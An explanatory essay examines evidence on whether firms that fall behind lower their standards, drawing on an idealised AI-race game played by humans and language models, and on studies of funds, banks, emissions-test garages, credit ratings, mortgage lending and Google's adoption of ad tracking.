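Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a game that relates more closely to safety. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to act for a company in a technology race.

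1. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps.
2. Each round also earns them points. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
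4. The player with more steps wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who are level split the prize.
5. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

If the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes behind gets no prize but keeps the points from each round and can't suffer a setback.

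Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their play. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

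This is surprising because the best strategy differs greatly between the two levels. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who does the same can expect about 27 points when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 7 when it is 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the player does better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on, which keeps them half a step behind. They give up the prize but avoid all risk of a setback, and average about 17 points. Being slightly behind can therefore be an advantage, so this version of the game is a poor test of how people respond to the threat of losing.

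Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. In a simple comparison, this group differed significantly from the other two. But 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent risk. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

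The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In exploratory analyses, researchers look for patterns they did not predict, so the patterns they find are more likely to be due to chance.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with their rival, the coefficient is 0.607, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, is 0.002.

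Some of this matching may come from pairs who happened to be alike. The preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). But that model could understate the matching. Fernández Domingos and Han paired people at random, so a pair's shared tendency may partly come from the players influencing each other early in the game.

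### Whether falling behind made players less safe

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

Both figures apply only when both players had just chosen Safe, because the analysis allows the effect of position to vary with the previous round's choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the effect rises by 0.466 to +0.170, so these players were more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. The table shows the effect for all four combinations of previous choices, using a player who would have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe if the two were level.

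| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe if one step ahead | Chance of Unsafe if one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% | 57% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% | 52% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% | 45% |

These totals probably have wide margins of error, but the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development clearly fits only the first row. Position makes almost no difference in the second row, where a cautious player has just seen a rival cut corners. A single coefficient for all four situations is +0.065, which is not significantly different from zero.

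*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. This gap follows from the rules, because each Unsafe choice is worth an extra half step, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins. It therefore doesn't show that leaders take more risks. Someone who took risks because they had fallen behind, and then won, would still count as a risk-taking winner.

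The same rule makes the coefficients hard to interpret. All players started level and with the same money, so they could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their rival. People inclined to choose Unsafe tend to get ahead and keep choosing it, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Adjusting for the first-round choice removes some of this distortion, which may explain why the adjusted coefficient is stronger. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign some players to start a few steps behind.

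### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time. It nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas the human players had barely distinguished between 60 and 90 per cent.

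The models also differed in how they responded to rivals. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and the rival's last move predicted little.

Pham and colleagues compared the choices of players in different positions in races among three to five companies. They tested two OpenAI models and sometimes added a sentence to the instructions saying that the company's executive was more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe.

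| Executive's described attitude to risk | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Willing to take risks | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description of the executive, companies that were behind took more risks, consistent with the lagging-firm claim. With a moderate or risk-tolerant executive, the leaders took more. Pham and colleagues suggest that the rules may cause this reversal, because companies that often choose Unsafe move into the lead. The description of the executive affected choices much more than rank did. With no description, the other model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 per cent of the time in every position, so rank hardly mattered.

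Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. These differences are hard to interpret because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies.

A model can give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not included in the comparison with humans. It stated the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but none of these results is good evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

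### Competition and concern for other people

In the AI race, players who choose Unsafe endanger only their own winnings. In *Monetary and Social Incentives in Multi-Tasking*, Stefan, Huber and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when other people stand to lose. They asked 286 finance professionals to solve puzzles against the clock. Before each puzzle, participants chose whether a correct answer would earn money for themselves or 10 euros for measles vaccinations. In some periods, they then learned how they ranked against 12 other professionals on the puzzles they had solved for themselves.

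People with a below-average rank shifted their effort from the charity to their own pay, while people with a good rank did the opposite. A similar shift occurred without a ranking, perhaps because people try to balance the two aims over time, but showing the ranking nearly doubled it. This is the best experimental evidence that being behind makes people less concerned about others. The two groups' shifts roughly cancelled out, so the ranking had no clear effect on the average split between charity and pay. The experiment didn't test matching, because participants never saw how much their rivals had done for charity. Doing less for a charity is also milder than endangering someone.

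Competition in general has only a small effect on moral behaviour. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on this effect, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. In one experiment, people were paid 10p for each puzzle they said they had solved. Those in the competitive version got another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much people exaggerated.

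Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations. An effect of this size means that about 52 per cent of the time, a random person who hadn't competed would behave better than a random person who had. There was no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that a single randomly chosen design could plausibly have produced anything from a worsening of 0.477 standard deviations to an improvement of 0.308, and that adding more participants would narrow this range only slightly. The same caution applies to the AI race experiment, because it used a single design. Most of the 45 teams compared competition with no competition, so their results bear on the general race to the bottom more than on lagging firms.

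### Companies outside the laboratory

Players in the AI race bear all the losses from their own risks, which companies often don't. Real managers could be more careful than the players, because they don't want to hurt people, or less careful, because others would bear most of the losses. The puzzle experiment gives some reason to expect managers whose firms are behind to be less careful.

Players also decide alone and answer to nobody. A company's board might veto a dangerous launch, but it might also demand faster growth if the company is losing ground. The games leave out regulators, who can raise the cost of matching, as in the example of the camera companies.

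*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) partly tested the effect of reputation. The experiment involved 864 students and 330 finance professionals, and in some versions the winners or losers were announced publicly. The announcements made little difference to the professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk without them. But the experiment concerned a reputation for good returns. A company with a reputation for unsafe products could lose customers for years, and a leading company has more customers to lose.

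The AI race also lasts only nine rounds on average, and the 100-point prize far exceeds the roughly 20 points a player can earn along the way. It therefore resembles the short race in the earlier model by Han and his co-authors, not the very long one in which copying can help keep players safe. Frontier AI developers compete for years and earn money as they go, but some may also expect a very large prize for getting ahead, so it is unclear which race theirs more closely resembles.

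## Statistical studies of competition, rank and misconduct

Most statistical studies of competition and misconduct compare firms that have many rivals with firms that have few, because researchers can easily count a firm's competitors but can seldom tell from outside whether it is desperate. These comparisons can show that competition lowers standards in general, but not that lagging firms lower them first.

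### Funds and banks with less to lose

Mutual funds are an exception, because they publish their returns and anyone can rank them. Investors put most of their new money into the funds with the best recent results, and fund companies earn more when they manage more money. A manager who is behind in the middle of the year may therefore want to take more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using data on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year then increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were ahead.

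Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. A few monthly returns give only a rough estimate of a fund's risk, and Busse attributed the earlier result to bias in those estimates.

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that managers who were behind took more risk than those who were ahead when they had little reason to fear dismissal, but less risk when dismissal was a serious threat. This fits poorly with the constraint link, which is the idea that a threat to survival makes people reckless. A threat probably encourages caution when a mediocre result is enough to survive, and gambling when only a very good one will do. For example, a company that will close unless it doubles its sales has more reason to gamble than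 one that needs only another quarter of steady sales to satisfy its bank.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether increased competition had reduced the charter value of US banks, and whether this had led them to take more risk. He estimated charter value by comparing a bank's stock market value with its book value. Banks with a higher ratio of market to book value held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that uninsured depositors considered them safer.

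However, good management could explain both the high ratio and the low risk, because investors also pay more for shares in a well-run bank. Keeley's measure concerns a bank's prospects, which are not the same as its rank.

Studies of other countries are less clear-cut. *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) used data on Spanish banks to test a model in which competition has two opposing effects. Cheaper loans make borrowers less likely to default, as Boyd and De Nicolò argued, but they also reduce the income from good loans that a bank needs to cover its losses on bad ones. In the model, risk first falls and then rises as the number of banks grows.

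In a 2010 version of the paper, the same economists found that market concentration, the share of the market held by a few banks, had no effect on risk. In the published version, they found some support for the curved pattern. But when they measured market power directly, by how far banks' loan prices exceeded their costs, banks with less market power took more risk, which supports Keeley's hypothesis. The other results show how much the answer can depend on how researchers measure competition.

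### Garages that pass cars that should fail

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, which are carried out by private garages that the state licenses. The state also fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, but it can pass a car that should fail. The owner then avoids a repair bill and is more likely to come back, while other people breathe the extra pollution.

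In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised a car's chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each additional rival reduced failures by about one in 80. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a rival nearby.

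They couldn't see any mechanic cheat, so they looked for places where cheating would be pointless or difficult.

- Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, which makes the trick easier on older cars. Each rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
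- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages when they have alternatives nearby. Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars.

An innocent explanation would have to account for all three patterns. But garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain competition caused the leniency.

Bennett and colleagues' results for new facilities fit the lagging-firm claim better. Forty per cent of new facilities closed within a year and another 34 per cent in the year after, so many were presumably short of customers. Bennett and colleagues write that these entrants "lead the 'race to the bottom'", but their estimates support this only in areas with many competing facilities. The table uses these estimates to show the difference in pass rates, in percentage points, from an established facility with no rival nearby.

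| Rivals within 0.2 miles | Established facility | Facility in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 1 | +0.07 | −0.66 |
| 3 | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| 5 | +0.37 | +0.51 |
| 8 | +0.58 | +1.39 |

Each additional rival increases a new facility's leniency four times as much as an established one's. But new facilities are stricter than established ones when they have few rivals, and become more lenient only when they have at least five nearby. Only about 6 per cent of the facilities in the study had that many. So in most places the new facilities, which were the most likely to close, were also the strictest. Perhaps they had not yet learned how to cheat, or feared a fine that an older business could survive. The figures for crowded areas are also the least certain, because the calculation assumes that every extra rival has the same effect, while across all facilities the effect seems to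 level off after about the sixth.

A weak position therefore seems to lower a garage's standards mainly where competition is intense. Bennett and colleagues did not test whether established garages became more lenient after a lenient one opened nearby, so their study provides no direct evidence of matching.

### Races that nobody has to be losing

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The study related cars' actual emissions to the strictness of the limits and the intensity of competition, which the researchers measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Volkswagen was one of the world's largest carmakers when regulators exposed its cheating in 2015, so large, established firms can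 respond to such pressure too.

Scientists also cut corners when they race. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these data to study competition to publish first. They estimated how promising each project had looked in advance and found that the more promising projects attracted more competitors, took less time and produced lower-quality structures.

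Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to study. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and lower quality was weaker among these scientists, which suggests that much of the loss in quality comes from the race to publish. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since the database opened in 1971.

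The penalty for losing such a race is smaller than one might expect. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams whose rivals published first were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their own work, although it received less attention. People may therefore rush even when the losers still get some of the reward. They also don't have to be behind to rush. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists hurry because somebody else might finish first, so a team with a good chance of winning has as much reason to worry as any other.

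### Credit ratings after a smaller agency grew

Two agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, had long dominated the market for credit ratings, which assess how likely a company is to repay its debts. The lagging firm, Fitch, was founded in 1913 and remained much smaller until new managers brought in fresh capital in 1989. It then grew, partly by merging with other agencies. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

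Companies pay for their own credit ratings and want high ones so they can borrow more cheaply, while investors use the ratings for free and want them to be accurate. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) asked whether the two leading agencies, Moody's and S&P, became more generous as Fitch grew. Fitch's share rose faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare each industry with itself over time and remove any change common to all industries.

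When Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the leaders' ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, as if about one company in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to one in nine and the evidence was weaker. For ratings of individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17. The effect on company ratings was larger for companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

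The ratings also became less informative. Companies S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safer where Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was large. Investors seem to have noticed, because the relationship between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was large.

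This looks like matching, especially since Fitch rated the same bonds 0.2 steps higher on average than the leaders did. But Becker and Milbourn favour an explanation based on reputation. Accurate ratings are expensive to produce, and an agency recovers the money slowly, through the future business its reputation brings in. If Fitch is going to take some of that business, the leaders have less reason to protect their reputations. This is the charter value argument again, and it would apply even if Fitch were stricter than the leaders. If it is right, stricter rules for Fitch would improve the leaders' ratings only to the extent that they slowed Fitch's growth.

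The leaders gave slightly lower ratings to bonds that Fitch also rated than to similar bonds in the same industry. This doesn't rule out copying, since companies may have gone to Fitch because the leaders had given them disappointing ratings.

Something other than Fitch's growth may have raised ratings in the industries where Fitch gained share. Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch's share was related to an industry's profits, its borrowing or the number of ratings issued, and found almost no relationship. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) added controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no evidence that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings, so the result is disputed. Even if it is right, it doesn't involve a desperate firm, because Fitch had new capital and was buying its competitors.

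Competition has improved standards in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of ratings of insurance companies, which became more informative after S&P entered a market that the agency A.M. Best had dominated. They also cite research finding that competition improved the work of equity analysts, who forecast companies' results.

Their explanation for the analysts is that investors want accurate forecasts, indirectly pay for them, and soon find out whether they were right. A company that pays for its own rating would rather have a flattering one, and the rating's accuracy may stay unclear for years because a bond can take 20 years to mature. The New York garages resemble the rating agencies in that a lower standard benefits the paying customer and harms other people. In such markets, any firm that competes harder for customers has a reason to lower its standards, whether it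 is ahead or behind.

### Mortgage lenders facing new competitors

The closest statistical test of matching is *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009), which examines whether established American mortgage lenders loosened their standards when new lenders entered the market in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. It pays particular attention to subprime lenders, which specialise in borrowers with weak or short credit histories.

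US law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report every application and whether they accepted it. Dell'Ariccia and his co-authors used tens of millions of these records.

1. In each of 379 metropolitan areas and each year from 2001 to 2006, they counted a lender as established if it was active there at the start of the year and as new if it entered during the year.
2. They calculated the percentage of applications that established lenders refused. A fall in this percentage is their sign of looser standards.
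3. They calculated what share of all applications went to new lenders.
4. They tested whether refusals fell when new lenders' share rose, comparing each area with itself in other years and removing changes that affected the whole country.
5. They also adjusted for local house prices, incomes, unemployment, self-employment, population, the number of lenders and the number of applications.

The fourth step rules out permanent features of an area, such as a wealthy population, and national events, such as a cut in interest rates, as explanations for the result. The comparison uses only the differences that remain, for example if new lenders arrived in Phoenix in 2004 but not in Cleveland.

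The table shows what happened to established lenders' refusals when new lenders' share of applications rose by 10 percentage points.

| Established lenders | Average refusal rate | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 51% | −1.5 | Strong |
| Prime | 17% | −0.2 | Weak |
| All | 25% | +0.2 | Not distinguishable from zero |

Among subprime lenders, the effect is clear but modest. A rise of one standard deviation (12 percentage points) in the new lenders' share went with a fall of about 1.8 percentage points in the refusal rate. One standard deviation of growth in the total number of applications went with a fall of 4 percentage points among all subprime lenders. The boom therefore seems to have loosened standards more than the new lenders did.

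An established lender's refusal rate can fall even if its standards stay the same. Suppose it receives 100 applications and refuses 51. A new lender with a reputation for leniency then attracts ten of those applicants, eight of whom the established lender would have refused. With the same standards, the established lender now refuses 43 of the remaining 90, or 48 per cent. Its refusal rate has fallen by 3 points, twice the effect in the table.

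Elsewhere in the paper, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues adjust for changes in who applied, using details such as income and loan size. They do not report this adjustment for the test of new lenders, and their data lack credit scores, which lenders rely on heavily. The table could also understate the loosening, because refusals would have risen if applicants rejected by established lenders had gone to the newcomers and then come back.

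A smaller problem is that a lender that is new in 2003 counts as established in 2004 if it stays. New subprime lenders refused 47 per cent of applications on average, compared with 51 per cent for established ones. In an area where new lenders kept arriving, the established group would include more and more of these lenient firms, and its average refusal rate would fall even if no older lender had changed its own rate.

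New lenders also choose which areas to enter. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found almost no correlation between past refusal rates and later entry, so new lenders don't seem to have preferred areas where established lenders were refusing many good applicants. A shared local cause is still possible, which is an example of Manski's reflection problem. If investors on Wall Street suddenly wanted to buy mortgages from one state, new lenders would move in and established lenders would loosen their standards at the same time, without either group influencing the other. Selling loans to investors did matter, since subprime lenders refused fewer applications in areas where lenders sold more of their loans within a year.

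Dell'Ariccia and his co-authors used the number and incomes of people moving into an area from elsewhere in the country as an outside influence on the number of subprime applications. They had no such influence for the arrival of new lenders. A merger between two national lenders could have provided one, if it brought a new competitor to some cities for reasons unrelated to those cities.

The paper's emphasis had changed by the time it was published in 2012. The published abstract attributes the loosening mainly to growing demand for loans and doesn't mention new lenders. It also reports that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. This is better evidence of lower standards than a fall in refusals, because it concerns how lenders judged the applications they received.

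If the 2009 result does reflect matching, a financially strong lender set the standard. The new lenders had a structural advantage in cheaper funding, paying average interest of 2.7 per cent on their liabilities, compared with 2.9 per cent for established lenders. Many were national institutions, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that smaller local lenders had to loosen their standards to compete with them. The newcomers were behind only in that they had no customers in the area yet, while the local firms that followed them were under a business constraint. Rescuing the weakest local lender might have helped it hold out for longer, but the pressure to loosen standards came from its stronger competitors.

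## Online advertising: how Google came to track users for ads

Like many of the new mortgage lenders, Google was financially strong when it entered display advertising, the business of selling banners and other ads on web pages. But it began with stricter privacy standards than the companies already there, and in 2009 it adopted their practice of tracking people from site to site.

Whether Google was the leader at the time depends on the measure. Its revenue in 2009 was $23.7 billion, more than three times that of Yahoo, its closest competitor. But it was still behind Yahoo in US display advertising, as the journalist Jessica Vascellaro reported in *Google Agonizes on Privacy as Ad World Vaults Ahead* (2010). Google was therefore a lagging firm copying the leaders in display advertising, but by total revenue it was a leader following weaker rivals, and it didn't need the display money to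 survive.

### Why display ads gain more from tracking

Someone who types "digital camera" into a search engine reveals what they want, so the search engine can show them an ad for cameras without knowing anything else about them. (A question to an AI chatbot can reveal as much.) Someone reading the news gives no such hint. *Profiling and Privacy*, a Saylor Academy textbook chapter, uses the example of a story about a North Korean nuclear test, which gives an advertiser almost no clue about what the reader might buy.

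Suppose a shop earns $20 from each camera it sells, and one in every 1,000 readers of a news page will buy one. Showing an ad to all 1,000 is worth $20 to the shop. If an advertising network has tracked these readers on other websites, it can pick out 40 who have been looking at cameras, including the buyer. Showing the ad to only those 40 is still worth $20, and the news site can sell the other 960 views to companies that sell cars, holidays or shoes. If 25 advertisers each find one buyer worth $20 among their own 40 readers, the page can earn up to $500 instead of $20.

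A search engine gains much less from tracking, because a search for cameras already shows who wants one. Google therefore had a structural advantage over the ad networks and, later, over Facebook. Without search queries, those companies had to learn people's interests in some other way.

### Paid listings in search results

Google had already faced a similar choice in search. GoTo, a search engine launched in 1998, auctioned places in its results and showed each advertiser's bid beside the listing. Other search engines then carried GoTo's paid listings, often under vague labels, or charged websites to appear in their ordinary results (paid inclusion). Many did so as their other advertising income fell after the dot-com crash, which fits the constraint link.

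In June 2002, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responded by letter to a complaint about these practices. They declined to take formal action but urged search companies to clearly distinguish paid listings from other results and to explain paid inclusion.

Google, still a recent entrant, labelled its ads, kept them apart from its search results and refused to sell paid inclusion, although other search engines mixed ads with results. In 2002 it adopted an auction much like that of its rival GoTo. Ask Jeeves and Microsoft's MSN dropped paid inclusion in 2004, though Yahoo started a new version the same year.

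Google helped to raise the standard while it was a young company that still needed income, as it made no profit until 2001. The FTC was pressing for the same change, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Google.

The higher standard didn't last. In 2012, when Google dominated search, it began charging shops to appear in its shopping results. A year later the FTC warned search companies that users were finding it harder to tell ads from other results. A dominant firm facing little competition better explains this decline than a desperate rival does.

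### Google's late start in display advertising

Tracking for display ads was common long before Google took it up. DoubleClick, which supplied websites and advertisers with the technology to place ads, used cookies to track people. Cookies are small files stored in a browser that let a company recognise the browser later. In 1999 DoubleClick bought a data broker that held people's names and addresses. After an FTC investigation it sold the broker at a loss, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. Advertising companies promised to tell people about tracking and let them opt out, and for some years most kept browsing records separate from names.

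Google was stricter. It chose ads for other companies' websites by the text of the page and did not set cookies to target them. It also refused to let advertisers work with companies that used cookies to place ads and measure their results. By 2006, AOL and Yahoo together had about 40 per cent of the US display market, and a growing number of advertisers were refusing to buy display ads from Google. Two senior employees, Gokul Rajaram and Tim Armstrong, tried to change the policy on other companies' cookies, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, refused.

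Susan Wojcicki, who managed Google's advertising products, later said that if Google had been too late with anything, it was this cookie. Battelle Media's *Thursday Signal* (2010) recounts her remark and adds that the refusal put Google years behind other ad networks. However, an archived privacy policy from Google (2007) describes a test in which the company set cookies to help advertisers serve and manage ads, so the refusal was not quite total.

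Google had another reason to hold back besides its founders' principles. People familiar with the company's thinking told Vascellaro that executives thought Google faced stricter expectations than obscure companies did, and preferred to let bolder competitors find out how far they could go. This resembles the model by Choi and his co-authors, in which a firm can gain by waiting to see what happens to a rival.

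Some evidence suggests that at least one rival turned to tracking because it lacked an advantage. *David Rosenblatt's Overview of Google's Display Strategy* (Bender, 2009) contains notes, sent to colleagues in January 2009, of a talk by Rosenblatt, who had come to Google from DoubleClick. Rosenblatt said that Yahoo realised in late 2006 that its audience could never grow as fast as the internet, because anyone could start a popular website cheaply. Yahoo therefore decided to sell ads on other companies' sites, where its data on people's behaviour would help it beat other networks. For example, it knew when 43 million people wanted to buy things such as a car or tickets.

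This only weakly supports the first two links. Rosenblatt was describing a competitor's reasoning from outside, and Yahoo, which had billions of dollars in revenue, was trying to keep growing rather than avoid bankruptcy. The constraint link fits small data companies such as BlueKai and eXelate even less well. Their business was trading in people's data, so they had no safer way of working to abandon under pressure.

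Google agreed to buy DoubleClick in 2007 for $3.1 billion and completed the purchase in 2008. Rosenblatt's account suggests that Google mainly wanted DoubleClick's ad server, the software a website uses to decide which ad to show, rather than the ability to track people. Google had struggled to build its own ad server, and even more to persuade websites to switch to it. Owning DoubleClick's would give Google access to far more advertising space. The purchase also brought in cookies, which Page had apparently disliked until then, and a staff used to working with them.

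### The slides of May 2008

The best evidence of matching is a set of slides dated 16 May 2008, which became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google's advertising business. Scott Spencer is listed as the file's author. In an email of 19 May, *Latest version of presentation for Product GPS*, Naughton (2008) told colleagues that Spencer and Neal Mohan had presented the slides at a product review attended by "Larry and Susan", presumably Page and Wojcicki.

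Spencer and Mohan proposed an exchange, an automated market in which any advertiser or ad network could bid for space on websites. Google's own advertising tools would then have to compete with networks such as AOL's Advertising.com. According to the slides, this meant that "we need to get into the interest based targeting game".

Their own example prices help to explain why. Google's ads earned about $10 per thousand views on pages about a single subject, but only $0.50 on navigation pages, whose text reveals little about the reader. Suppose a tenth of the views on a navigation page come from people about to buy something and are worth $4.10 per thousand, while the rest are worth $0.10. The average is $0.50. A network that tracks people can tell the two groups apart and bid accordingly. Without tracking, Google would bid $0.50 per thousand for all the views, lose the valuable ones and win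 only those worth $0.10. Prudent banks have a similar problem in Hellmann's model, where gambling banks can outbid them for deposits.

In the slides, Google's staff gave competition with rival networks as the reason to start targeting people by interest. This is close to conclusive evidence of Google's motive, because they wrote it privately, almost a year before Google launched such ads, when they had no need to justify the decision to the public.

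But Google would face this competition largely because it was opening its own exchange, which it hoped would become the largest marketplace for ads. Spencer and Mohan also described the option of keeping rivals out until Google's tools were competitive. That would protect revenue for a while, but other companies might meanwhile come between Google and the websites whose ad space it sold. Google was therefore partly defending its business and partly trying to expand it.

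One slide listed "controversial elements" of the plan. Ad buyers could set cookies to show someone more ads later, or to collect data for resale. Each practice would require the website's agreement, but visitors to the site would get only a notice. Page cautiously approved developing the business case. Naughton recorded his reservations about which exchanges and competitors to let in, but none specifically about privacy.

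### Interest-based advertising in March 2009

In July 2008, another internal slide, titled "Get in the Game", compared Google with its competitors. Google had fewer ways to measure an ad's effectiveness than Microsoft's Atlas, and it couldn't target people by the sites they had visited, as AOL's Tacoda could. Vascellaro reported that Google then began to set a DoubleClick cookie on every page where it sold a display ad, but that internal resistance kept it from using the cookie to target people. The slide also supports the matching link, though the rivals it names belonged to large companies.

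Late in 2008, Aitan Weinberg, a product manager who had come from DoubleClick, compiled a seven-page "vision statement". Its ideas included a marketplace for personal data and using information from Gmail to target ads on other websites. It called Google's search data the best source of user interests on the internet and added that "No other player could compete". This is better evidence that Google saw an opportunity than that it felt forced to follow anyone.

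Techdirt's *Compare And Contrast Google To Microsoft On The Privacy vs. Ads Question* dismissed the statement as a mid-level employee's brainstorming, full of ideas that everyone knew were non-starters. A person familiar with the document also told Vascellaro that nobody had presented it to senior executives. These are good reasons not to treat Weinberg's ideas as company policy, but they don't apply to the May 2008 slides, which Spencer and Mohan presented to Page.

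According to a single unnamed person who knew of the meeting, Page and Brin shouted at each other in front of about a dozen executives in early 2009 over how far to go in tracking users for ads. Brin was reportedly more reluctant but eventually gave way. If this account is accurate, Google's owners were still willing to give up some profit for privacy shortly before the launch. Shleifer's idea that owners become less ethical as they get poorer doesn't explain why this changed, because Google was still highly profitable, although its growth had slowed.

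On 11 March 2009, Wojcicki announced the new ads in Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009). A cookie would record visits to sites in Google's network and assign the browser to interest categories such as gardening or cars. Advertisers could also reach people who had already visited their websites. Wojcicki wrote that a search term or the content of a page sometimes gave too little information, and that advertisers and websites had long asked for such ads. She added that "Many companies already provide interest-based advertising". This last point is consistent with Google matching its competitors, but a company would also say it to make a controversial product seem normal.

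Google added protections that many of its rivals lacked. People could see and edit their interest categories and install a plug-in that kept them opted out even if they deleted their cookies. Battelle Media considered these controls the best in the industry and noted that Facebook and others had imitated them. Although Google lowered its own standard by tracking people, it raised the standard for how much control they had.

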